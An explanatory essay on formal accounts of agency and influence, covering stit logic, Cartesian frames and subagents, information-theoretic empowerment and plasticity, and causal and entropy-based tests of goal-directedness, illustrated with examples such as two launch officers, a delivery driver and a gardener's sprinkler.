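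An agent can ensure an outcome if it is possible for the agent to see to it that the outcome holds. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) calls this possibility causal ability and contrasts it with epistemic ability, which takes account of what the agent knows. For example, a burglar who can enter any combination has the causal ability to open a safe, but he lacks the epistemic ability if he doesn't know which combination is correct. The definition of "ensurable" also leaves out knowledge. A row that guarantees the outcome must exist, but the agent need not be able to identify it.

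Deliberative stit logic also rules out a form of delegation, as *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) highlights. One agent can never see to it that a different agent sees to something. Suppose a dispatcher's choice guaranteed that a driver would see to it that a parcel gets delivered. Because agents are independent, the driver still has all of his options after the dispatcher has chosen, so every one of those options would have to lead to delivery. But then the parcel would be delivered whatever the driver did, so he would not have seen to it.

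This agrees with Alvarez's view that Black could make Jones's body move but could not make him act. But it does not independently support that view, because the logic assumes that nobody can remove anybody else's choices. Someone who thinks a manager can get an employee to do something will reject this assumption, or will say that getting someone to do something requires only that they are very likely to do it.

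### Subagents

In ordinary use, a subagent is a part of an agent that we also treat as an agent. Garrabrant and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a relation between two frames that have the same set of outcomes. It covers a football player and the team, and also a person who has given up some options and the same person before giving them up.

There are several equivalent definitions. The *currying* definition takes its name from a way of splitting a function of several inputs into steps. Let *C* be the player's frame and *D* the team's. Then *C* is a subagent of *D*, written *C* ◁ *D*, if we can describe the player as taking part in a smaller game whose outcomes are the team's options. The rows of the smaller game are the player's options, its columns are what the teammates might do, and each cell contains the option that the team ends up taking. That option then meets the team's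 environment, such as the opposing side and the weather, and produces the final outcome:

*a* • (*x*, *f*) = (*a* ⋄ *x*) ⋆ *f*

Here *a* is the player's option, *x* is what the teammates do, *f* is the state of the team's environment, *a* ⋄ *x* is the team's resulting option, and ⋆ gives the outcome of that option in *f*. The frame this produces must be the same as *C* once we delete duplicate rows and columns. Ruiz satisfies the definition because he plays a small game with Novak that selects one of the pair's four options, and that option determines whether the missile launches.

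The *covering* definition uses pairs of functions, which we can think of as translations between frames. A translation (*g*, *h*) from *C* to *D* turns each option *a* of *C* into an option *g*(*a*) of *D*, and each environment state *f* of *D* into an environment state *h*(*f*) of *C*. The outcomes must agree:

*a*·*h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*

*C* is a subagent of *D* if the translations between them cover every column of *C*, meaning that each column is *h*(*f*) for some translation and some *f*. Covering Ruiz's table takes two translations. In the first, Novak turns her key, so "turn the key" becomes "both turn their keys" and "leave the key alone" becomes "only Novak turns her key". This covers the left-hand column. In the second, Novak leaves her key alone, so his options become "only Ruiz turns his key" and "neither turns a key", which covers the right-hand column.

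The covering definition also implies that the larger agent can ensure everything its subagent can, provided that the subagent's frame has at least one column. Suppose an option *a* ensures *S* for the subagent. Under any translation, the larger agent's option *g*(*a*) gives the outcome *a*·*h*(*f*) in every state *f*, and that outcome is in *S*. This corresponds to Wang's result that coalitions do not lose power by gaining members.

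The same definitions cover giving up an option. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver can take a road by the sea, a highway or a country road. She values the seaside trip at 1 if it rains, 5 if it is cloudy and 7 if it is sunny. She values the highway at 5 and the country road at 6 in any weather. With all three roads available, she can ensure a value of at least 6. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she can ensure only 5. The driver who has made this commitment is a subagent of the driver who hasn't. Her "smaller game" has a single column because nobody else takes part in it, and the country road never comes up in it.

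In both cases, the smaller agent has lost part of the larger agent's choice. The driver has closed off an option, while the football player must leave part of the decision to teammates, who now count as part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call a subagent with fewer options *additive*, because we must add options to recover the original agent. They call a subagent like the football player *multiplicative*, because the team's options are combinations of what its members do.

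They also prove that every subagent relation breaks down into an additive step and a multiplicative step. Suppose a delivery firm that could use trucks or bicycles decides to use only trucks. The trucks-only firm is an additive subagent of the original firm, and one of its drivers is a multiplicative subagent of the trucks-only firm. Because the subagent relation is transitive, the driver is also a subagent of the original firm. Similarly, the assistant in the company's sales department is a subagent of that department but not of the finance department.

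### Cake or pie

A subagent need not be smaller or less powerful than the agent it belongs to, and two different agents can even be subagents of each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are going to have either cake or pie. Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide:

| Alice's options | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | Cake | Cake |
| Choose pie | Pie | Pie |
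| Let Bob decide | Cake | Pie |

As a team, Alice and Bob simply decide what to have. Their frame has one column and two rows, cake and pie.

Alice is a subagent of the team in the same way that a football player is a subagent of a football team. She and Bob each make a choice, and together they select one of the team's two options.

The team is also a subagent of Alice. Suppose she commits to making the decision herself, which deletes the bottom row. Bob's choice no longer matters, so the two columns are identical and we can merge them. This leaves a frame with one column and two rows, cake and pie, which is the team's frame. Alice with this commitment is a subagent of Alice without it, and the theory does not distinguish her new frame from the team's.

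Alice and the team are still not equivalent, because her original frame has a third row that differs from the others, and merging cannot remove it. They do have the same power over dessert, since each can ensure cake and each can ensure pie. The subagent relation therefore cannot rank agents by size or authority. It also cannot replace the part-to-whole relation, since a team of two is not part of one of its members.

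### How detail changes control

The result about Alice depends on describing the outcome only as cake or pie. If we also record who made the decision, the team can ensure the outcome "Bob chooses cake", because the two can agree that Alice will leave the decision to Bob and that he will pick cake. Alice alone can't ensure this. An agent can ensure everything its subagents can, so the team is no longer a subagent of Alice.

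Garrabrant and colleagues represent the change from a detailed description to a coarser one as a function *p* that assigns a coarse outcome to each detailed one. We keep the frame's rows and columns and replace every outcome *w* with *p*(*w*). In their example, a person may or may not ask for chocolate and, depending on what is available, receives an apple, an orange or chocolate. If we record only how much the person enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the four columns reduce to two because it no longer matters which fruit was available.

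Describing outcomes more coarsely can remove control. If we record which keys the officers turned, there are four possible outcomes, and Ruiz controls whether he turns his key. If we record only whether the missile launches, he controls nothing. This coarser description cannot express "Ruiz turns his key", because he turns it in one outcome with a launch and one without. When both descriptions can express a statement exactly, an agent controls it under both or under neither, so describing the launch in more detail cannot give Ruiz control over it.

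Almost every system controls something if we describe outcomes in enough detail. If the outcome includes a record of which option the agent took, then any agent with at least two options can control that record. Asking whether a system controls anything is therefore not very informative. We learn more by asking whether it controls a specific outcome we care about, such as whether a parcel arrives.

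Even what an agent can observe depends on the level of detail. Imagine a computer program that receives a number and has to report whether it is prime. If we record only whether the number is prime and what the program answers, the program can observe whether the number is prime, because it can give one answer for primes and another for the rest. But suppose that calculating the answer heats the processor, and that we record this too. To observe whether the number is prime, the program would now need an option that gives different answers for primes and other numbers, but whose outcome for primes, including a cool processor, is the same as if it always answered "prime" without calculating. It has no such option, so in the theory's sense it can no longer observe whether the number is prime.

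### Options without goals

A Cartesian frame represents an agent's options, but not its goals or what it will do. It also does not explain why something has the options in the frame's rows, so one can write down a frame even for the atmosphere. Every frame also has a counterpart with its rows and columns exchanged, in which the environment takes the place of the agent. Being the "agent" of a frame is therefore no evidence of being an agent in any richer sense.

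On ice, a wheel of the delivery truck locks only if the driver presses the brake pedal hard and the brake controller keeps the pressure up. Either of them can prevent this, the driver by taking a foot off the pedal and the controller by easing the pressure, but neither can ensure it alone. The table is the same as the one for the two officers, with "the wheel locks" in place of "launch". Ruiz may have wondered whether he would ever turn his key, while the controller follows a fixed rule, but the frames don't represent this difference.

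The word "subagent" has the same limitation. Even if the driver who gave up the country road counts as a subagent of her earlier self, there is still only one driver. Calling a truck's brakes or a company's sales department a subagent describes how its options fit into those of the whole, but not whether it wants anything. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest asking whether the values of subagents agree with those of the larger agent, but we would first have to add values to the frames.

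## How much influence a system has

By the strict standard of Cartesian frames, a driver who arrives on time 95 per cent of the time has no control over punctuality. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, can measure such partial influence. We treat an action as a signal and its result as the message that arrives. If nothing else links the two, the more an observer could learn about the action from the result, the more influence the action had.

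### Empowerment

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

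Here *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once we know *X*. The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information between signal and message that a sender can achieve by changing how often they use each signal.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, apply this to anything with sensors and a means of acting. A system's *empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later observes:

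empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), taken over all probability distributions for *A*

*A* is a sequence of actions, and *S* is what the sensors register after the last of them.

Suppose a lever at a depot has one position that raises a barrier and one that lowers it, but faulty wiring reverses the effect one time in ten. If the operator uses both positions equally often, the barrier is equally likely to end up raised or lowered, so the entropy of its final position is 1 bit. Once we know the lever's position, we are unsure only about whether the wiring reversed the effect, and that uncertainty is *H*(0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The operator's empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, since no other way of using the lever gives more. If the wiring reversed the effect half the time, the lever would have no influence and the empowerment would be 0. If it always reversed the effect, the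 empowerment would be 1 bit, the same as with perfect wiring.

Leaving at six instead of eight raises the driver's chance of delivering a parcel on time from 70 to 95 per cent. By the same calculation, however, the choice of departure time can provide only about 0.09 bits of information about whether the parcel arrives on time. Most parcels are punctual either way, so a punctual delivery is weak evidence of when the driver left, although the customer may still consider the difference in punctuality large.

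When actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results a system can produce. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, gives the example of an agent in a corridor three squares long, which can step left, step right or stay put. From the middle it can reach three squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At either end a wall blocks one direction, so it can reach only two squares and its empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, its empowerment falls to 0.58 bits. Empowerment can therefore depend on what a system knows, unlike the definition of "ensurable".

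Empowerment counts only influence that the system can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see you make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any result, this adds nothing to your empowerment. Similarly, an agent that can see but not hear, and whose only action is to make sounds, has no empowerment, even if the sounds affect others. To measure influence more generally, we can replace the sensor reading with any later outcome, as in the example of the departure time.

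Empowerment also measures what a system could do, regardless of what it does. A parked truck with a full tank gives its driver more empowerment than one with an empty tank, even if the driver is asleep. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which depends on how the agent believes it responds. Locke's man, who doesn't know that his door is locked, has 1 bit of subjective empowerment over whether he leaves the room, but no objective empowerment.

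### Two parts and one outcome

Matching Pennies follows a pattern that engineers call *exclusive-or*. An exclusive-or circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, just as the coins differ if exactly one of them shows heads.

Suppose the second player decides by flipping a fair coin. The first player gets a match half the time with heads and half the time with tails, so the choice carries 0 bits into the outcome. The same is true of the second player if the first one flips a coin. But the two choices together completely determine whether the coins match, and so carry 1 bit. In symbols, if *A* and *B* are the choices and *R* is the result,

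*I*(*A*; *R*) = 0, *I*(*B*; *R*) = 0, *I*(*A*, *B*; *R*) = 1

The first player's influence depends on the second player's habits. If the second player lays down heads nine times in ten, the game is like the faulty lever, and the first player's choice can carry 0.53 bits. If the first player can see the other coin before choosing, the choice can carry 1 bit. The influence of a manager who acts through subordinates also depends on what other people do.

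The table compares Matching Pennies, the two officers' keys, and two people who each have their own lamp. The figures are in bits. In every column but the last, the other person decides by flipping a fair coin.

| Outcome | One person alone | One person who sees the other's choice first | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the coins match | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the missile launches | 0.32 | 0.5 on average | 1 |
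| Which of the two lamps are lit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If we add up what each person can do alone, we get the right total for the lamps, too little for the missile, and nothing at all for the coins. In other cases the sum is too high. If the second person always copies the first, each lamp decision still carries 1 bit on its own, but the pair's decisions also carry only 1 bit, because it is the same bit twice. Capdepuy accounts for the difference with a term called *synergy*:

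*I*(*A*, *B*; *R*) = *I*(*A*; *R*) + *I*(*B*; *R*) + synergy

Synergy is 1 bit in Matching Pennies and −1 bit when one person copies the other. We therefore cannot find the influence of a whole by adding up the influence of each part measured alone. A large influence for the pair also does not show that either member has any influence alone.

Even the pair's total can depend on whether its members coordinate. Suppose two people can each push a button or not, and the outcome is the number of pushes. If they choose independently, they can transmit at most 1.5 bits. If they can coordinate, they can make 0, 1 and 2 pushes equally likely and transmit 1.58 bits. Capdepuy sampled many channels with two people, two options each and four outcomes, and found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity, but could not prove that none exists. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex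 Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

### Feedback

Mutual information has no direction, so it can overstate a system's influence when the system responds to what it observes. Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days, at random, and a driver takes a raincoat only if it rained the day before. The coat has no influence on the weather, but over 100 days the records of the two have 99 bits of mutual information, because you can infer the weather on every day but the last from the coat.

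Capdepuy therefore replaces mutual information with *directed information* when actions can depend on earlier observations. According to *Directed Information* (2026), the present definition comes from a 1990 paper by James Massey, and the idea goes back to work by Hans Marko in the 1960s. If *A*(1:*n*) stands for the actions from step 1 to step *n*, and *O*(1:*n*) for the observations that follow each of them, then

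*I*(*A*(1:*n*) → *O*(1:*n*)) = Σ *I*(*A*(1:*i*); *O*(*i*) | *O*(1:*i*−1)), summed from *i* = 1 to *n*

Directed information sums, over all steps, how much the actions so far add to what we could already predict about the next observation from earlier observations. We can infer from yesterday's weather whether the driver has a coat today, so the coat adds nothing and the sum is 0. Empowerment with feedback is the largest directed information that any policy can produce. If the system ignores its observations, directed information equals mutual information.

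### Plasticity

The 99 bits in the raincoat example flow from the weather to the driver. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *plasticity* for the amount of information that flows from a system's observations into its actions. A sprinkler on a timer has none, because nothing it could observe would change what it does.

Ordinary directed information covers two sequences of the same length that both begin at the first step. To ask how a driver's week of training affects the following month, we need to choose two different periods. Abel and colleagues define a *generalized directed information* from *X* between steps *a* and *b* to *Y* between steps *c* and *d*:

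*I*(*X*(*a*:*b*) → *Y*(*c*:*d*)) = Σ *I*(*X* so far; *Y*(*i*) | the past), summed over the steps *i* from *c* to *d*, leaving out any before *a*

Here "*X* so far" is the part of *X* between steps *a* and *b* that has happened by step *i*. "The past" is everything in *X* before step *a* and everything in *Y* before step *i*. Taking the past as given removes what earlier events already explain. Otherwise, an event before the training week that affected both periods could look like an effect of the training.

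The new measure obeys a conservation law. The information that a system's actions and observations share, given what came before, equals the flow from actions to observations plus the flow from observations to actions. In the raincoat example, 0 bits flow from the coat to the weather and 99 flow from the weather to the coat, for a total of 99 shared bits.

A system can have high plasticity without learning. The driver's rule about coats never changes, yet it produces almost as much plasticity as the situation allows. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore recommends reporting plasticity alongside a separate measure of how much the system updates itself. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how observations affect a system's choice of policy. This is closer to measuring learning, but learning also requires the system to adapt to the consequences of its actions.

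When an agent interacts with an environment, each one's actions are the other's observations, so the empowerment of each equals the plasticity of the other. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob. The influence of Alice's bets on Bob's play is both her empowerment and his plasticity. An agent has no empowerment in an environment that does not respond to its actions, however capable the agent may be elsewhere.

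### A limit on the sum

Since both quantities draw on the same shared information, they compete for it. Let *m* be the smaller of two numbers: the number of actions in a period times the logarithm of the options available for each, and the number of observations times the logarithm of the possibilities for each. Abel and colleagues prove that

empowerment + plasticity ≤ *m*

For the driver with the raincoat, *m* is 100 bits. Plasticity takes up 99 of them, which leaves at most 1 bit for influence on the weather, even in a town where coats could cause rain.

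Abel and colleagues also describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light comes on at random. In the last room, the lever fully controls the light. The rooms in between change gradually from one extreme to the other. The first room offers the mouse the most new information to respond to, and the last offers it the most influence. But the theorem sets only an upper limit, so a system far below it can become both more plastic and more empowered. The theorem also applies to a single pair of periods, so a system can be highly plastic at one time and highly empowered at another.

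Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, investigated what happens if a system tries to maximise its plasticity. A Bellman equation, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, expresses the value of a situation as the gain from the next step plus the value of the situation that follows. Theirs is

*V*(*s*, *a*) = max over π of the average of [log(π(*a*′ | *s*, *a*, *s*′) / *q*(*a*′ | *s*, *a*)) + γ*V*(*s*′, *a*′)]

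The last state and action are *s* and *a*, the next ones are *s*′ and *a*′, π is the policy, and *q* is the probability of the next action before we know the next state. The logarithm therefore measures how much the state affects the action. The factor γ < 1 reduces the weight of later steps. Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly updating a first guess with this equation leads to a single solution.

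In a test with two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. In a larger test, the agent chose to enter a room where every action sent it to a random square rather than one where it could move freely.

Lucas and Precup also prove that a system can always maximise the equation with a deterministic policy, one that leaves nothing to chance. If we know what such a system has observed, we also know what it will do. Its actions therefore give us no further information about what comes next, so the directed information from them is 0 in any environment. This 0 measures the influence the system exercises with that policy, and the same system could have had plenty of influence with another.

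### Which one is the agent?

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, but they leave a full analysis to later work. The proposal sensibly excludes the sprinkler, which responds to nothing, and a weathervane, which responds to the wind but has no influence on it.

But the proposal doesn't determine which of two interacting systems is the agent. Abel and colleagues define an agent as a function from past events to probabilities for the next action, and an environment as a function from past events to probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns each definition into the other. The mirror result implies that whenever a system passes the test in a given environment, the environment passes too. This seems right for Alice and Bob but wrong for a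 driver and an icy road. Cartesian frames have the same symmetry, and in both theories we have to decide which side is the agent before measuring anything.

Predictable environments cause another problem. Suppose Alice plays chess against a program that always gives the same reply to the same sequence of moves. Her earlier moves determine its replies, so the replies add no information. Her measured plasticity is 0 even if she studies each reply for ten minutes, and by the proposed test she is not an agent during the game. Abel and colleagues answer that an environment that could not have gone differently gives her no alternatives to respond to, and that measuring the effect on her beliefs or memory could give a different result. That reply seems reasonable for the measure, but it makes the test less convincing as a definition of agency, because Alice is plainly playing chess.

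The result of the test also depends on whether we count actual or potential influence. Like Lucas and Precup's policy, the truck's brakes follow a fixed rule, so their actual empowerment is 0. A perfectly predictable driver would also fail. If we count potential influence, the brakes pass easily, because different pressures would produce different wheel speeds.

### Influence that serves no goal

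Empowerment doesn't measure what anyone wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) demonstrates this with a robot that assists a person. The person has one of four possible goals, the robot doesn't know which, and there are three steps in which to act. The robot can set things up in two ways.

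- It can give the person a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, and block every route to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 options, and three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment.
- It can disable the switches and let the person reach any of the goals. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, so there are 13 possible courses of events and log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits of empowerment.

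A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the board, even though the board makes every goal unreachable. The board's advantage in empowerment grows without limit as the number of switches and steps increases.

Much of the capacity in these examples would also go unused. Someone who pursues one of four goals needs at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits to select it, however large the capacity is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the unused part the *capacity margin*. To use the full capacity, a person would have to vary their actions at random, which someone pursuing a goal has no reason to do.

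*Goal revelation* is Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' term for the information that a person's goal carries about what happens. Measuring only this would correctly give the board of switches a score of 0, but it would not distinguish a working control panel from one with its wires crossed. In their example, a person has two possible goals and reaches the intended one 90 per cent of the time, which gives 0.9 bits. If we cross the wires so that pursuing each goal produces the other's outcome, the score is still 0.9 bits, even though the person never gets what they want.

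These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no wires were crossed. Empowerment and goal revelation usually rose and fell together, but the same state scored highest on both measures in only 57.8 per cent of environments. They prove that if a person can reliably attain each of their possible goals, goal revelation and empowerment must both be at least a certain size. However, no amount of empowerment guarantees that the person can attain even one of those goals.

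## Why influence is not enough: goals, adaptation and the choice of boundary

The atmosphere has a large influence on the climate. In a summary of Cartesian frames for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah treats it as an agent with two options, trapping sunlight or not trapping it. Its environment consists of the ice sheets, which may or may not melt:

| The atmosphere's options | The ice melts | The ice stays frozen |
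|---|---|---|
| Trap sunlight | Hot | Neutral |
| Don't trap sunlight | Neutral | Cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer by trapping sunlight, and can prevent a hot world by not trapping it. If the ice has an even chance of melting, this choice can carry 0.5 bits into the climate, over five times what the driver's departure time can carry into punctuality. But nobody thinks the atmosphere is an agent, including Shah, who picked the example because it feels so unnatural. The atmosphere formally has both options and influence, so an agent must need something more.

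### Four conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, require an agent to be an individual, to be the active source of what it does, and to regulate its activity by a norm. Abel and colleagues, in their paper on frame-dependence, split the requirement about norms in two. On their version, a system has agency if

1. it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings,
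2. it is the source of its own actions,
3. it has a goal, and
4. it adapts what it does to what it observes, in order to pursue that goal.

Barandiaran and colleagues test their conditions for agency on simple cases. A gas in a container is not an individual, because the container sets the gas's limits. A kitten warming up against its mother is an individual, and the warmth is good for it, but the mother is the source of the activity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but serve no goal. A bacterium that swims towards food meets every condition.

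Being the source of an action is surprisingly hard to define. It can't just mean supplying the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical influence doesn't settle it either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it go through nearly the same motions after the first split second, and gravity dominates both. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a difference in who changes the terms of the interaction. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment, each affects how the other changes:

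d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

So far the two are on an equal footing, as in Cartesian frames and the theory of plasticity. But *F* and *G* also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is solid ground underfoot. An agent sometimes changes these conditions itself:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *p* stands for the conditions the agent can change. By jumping, the diver changes them from solid ground to free fall. The environment can also change such conditions, for example if the cliff crumbles, but Barandiaran and colleagues think it typically doesn't do so systematically. That breaks the symmetry between agent and environment in clear cases, though "typically" leaves plenty of room for dispute.

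The atmosphere meets these criteria poorly. It thins out gradually into space, and how much heat it traps depends on gases that volcanoes, plants and people have put there. A bacterium that swims away from food fails by the standard of its own survival, but a cool planet would not be a failure by any standard of the atmosphere's own. The atmosphere also lacks adaptive steering, because its gases would absorb heat by the same physical laws even if absorbing heat somehow cooled the planet.

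### Mr Jones and the timer

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this last point into a test by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm passes because it would set different prices if its customers cared less about price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly may block the water as well as a plug, but it fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

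The test uses a diagram called a mechanised causal graph. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain it with the sprinkler from their earlier example, which belongs to a Mr Jones. The graph starts with two variables: whether the sprinkler is on, and how green the grass is. An arrow means that changing one variable while holding the others fixed can change the other:

sprinkler → grass

This arrow represents influence. It would be the same if a timer ran the sprinkler.

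Next, we give each variable a *mechanism*, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The sprinkler's mechanism is the watering policy, such as "on every morning in July". The grass's mechanism is the way that this kind of grass responds to water. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable:

watering policy → sprinkler

grass mechanism → grass

Finally, we find out whether one mechanism affects the other. We replace the lawn with a variety that needs half as much water, tell Mr Jones, and see what he does. He waters less, so we add

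grass mechanism → watering policy

The sprinkler affects the grass, but this arrow points the other way, because how the grass would respond affects what Mr Jones does with the sprinkler. A timer would keep watering the new lawn at the same hour, so its graph doesn't have this arrow.

The experimenter has to change the mechanism, here the way the grass responds to water, and not just how wet the grass is. If a neighbour empties a bucket over the lawn one afternoon, the grass is wetter that day but still responds to water as before, so Mr Jones has no reason to change his policy. It also matters that we look at the policy and not just at behaviour, as a sprinkler with a moisture sensor shows.

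| Change | Mr Jones | Sprinkler with a sensor | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new lawn needs half the water | Adopts a new policy | Runs less often under the same rule | Carries on |
| The tank now contains weedkiller | Stops spraying when he finds out | Sprays whenever the soil is dry | Carries on |

The sensor makes the sprinkler respond to the lawn, but the sprinkler's rule for turning readings into watering never changes. While the tank has water, people can easily mistake following this rule for caring about the grass.

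Kenton and colleagues can also identify what an agent cares about for its own sake. Suppose Mr Jones is selling his house and waters his lawn because he thinks green grass will raise the price. He then learns that the only buyer plans to pave the garden. If he stops adjusting the watering to the type of grass, he wanted green grass only as a means to a higher price. If he goes on adjusting it, he wants green grass for some other reason, possibly for its own sake.

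A further check is whether the policy changes because of the action's consequences. Kenton and colleagues count an adaptation as goal-directed only if it disappears once the action can no longer affect anything. If a landscaping firm resets the timer to suit whatever turf it lays, even at houses where the sprinkler has no hose, the adaptation fails this check, because the setting varies with the grass but not because of anything watering would do.

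They prove that the procedure finds all the decisions and goals in a system, and no false ones, if several assumptions hold. One is that agents always respond optimally to every intervention. Real people may not hear about the new turf, or may not bother to change the settings. Even an ideal agent sometimes has no reason to adapt. In their main example, a mouse can go left or right on ice, and slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

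0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and by going left, with probability 0.3. If the cheese is more often on the left, the mouse should switch. But if we only reduce the probability that it is on the right from 0.9 to 0.6, going right is still better, by 0.55 to 0.45. An experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse isn't an agent.

A thermostat fails the test, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if we rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they say that the process of training a program by reinforcement learning passes the test, but the program's policy fails it after training because it is usually frozen by then.

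This verdict on trained programs is open to question. Miehling and colleagues, who base their own definition of agency on the test, say that a language model adapts by using the context of a conversation, even though its parameters stay fixed. If we tell a model that a command which used to save files now deletes them, and it stops using the command, it seems to have done just what Mr Jones did when he heard about the turf. Someone could object that the model has a single policy that already covers such news. But we could also say that Mr Jones has always had a single policy, which is to give any lawn the water he thinks it needs. Whether something adapts therefore depends partly on what we count as its policy.

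### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a graded measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. By this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal.

Suppose another mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each half the time, and goes towards it on 80 per cent of occasions. Our hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese, so we give the outcome a utility *U* of 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. We can't assume that it always succeeds, so we consider a range of predictions, from an aimless mouse to a perfect one:

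π(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β × E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

This is the probability that the mouse makes decision *d* in situation *s*. E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the average utility of that decision, and the sum runs over all the decisions *d*′ the mouse could make. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. As β increases, it more reliably does what serves the goal. For each level of success, the formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves it, so we assume nothing about the mouse apart from its goal and its competence.

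We then choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does, and compare the prediction with a random guess among its *n* options:

goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [log π(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

The best β here predicts that the mouse will succeed 80 per cent of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options. If there are several decisions, their scores add up.

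MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, so influence is necessary for a positive score, though not sufficient. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always finds it, because the score measures how unlikely a mouse's record with cheese is to be an accident, and the two records are equally unlikely. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make scores for avoidance negative.

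They also tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid beside a cliff while gusts of wind push it around. The agent always followed the best possible policy. It scored 37.8 for the true goal when there was one goal square, but only 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. An easy goal gives weaker evidence because many policies reach it without being aimed at it. When an algorithm looked for whichever goal best explained the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it behaved like an agent whose goal included only those squares.

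The measure does not distinguish Mr Jones from a timer under normal conditions. If the lawn needs water every day and both water it every day, assuming that they want green grass predicts both perfectly, and each scores 1 bit per day. Now suppose we replace half of all lawns with a variety that rots if anyone waters it. Mr Jones waters only the lawns that need it and still scores 1 bit. The timer waters them all and gets green grass half the time, so no β predicts it better than a random guess, and it scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness under interventions like this one, but leave it to future work. Combining the measure with interventions works better than using either alone, at least in this example. It separates Mr Jones from the timer, and would also give a forgetful gardener a score between theirs.

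Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that under this measure a mouse searching desperately for cheese in a maze that has none scores 0, the same as a mouse wandering aimlessly. They also object that if the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether the mouse wanted to end up there. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that a score of 0 means only that we have no evidence of a goal. This seems right, but it makes the score a poor guide to systems that want things they can't yet get.

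One way round the problem is to allow for a system's ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a system can do in controlled tasks, then compares its performance with the best it could achieve using those abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in language models, this measure differs from plain performance and carries over from one task to another. The 2026 paper instead looks inside a model during a navigation task for its representation of its surroundings and its plan. We can then judge the model's behaviour by what it believes. For example, if a mouse wrongly thinks the cheese is on the left, going left is a sign that it wants cheese.

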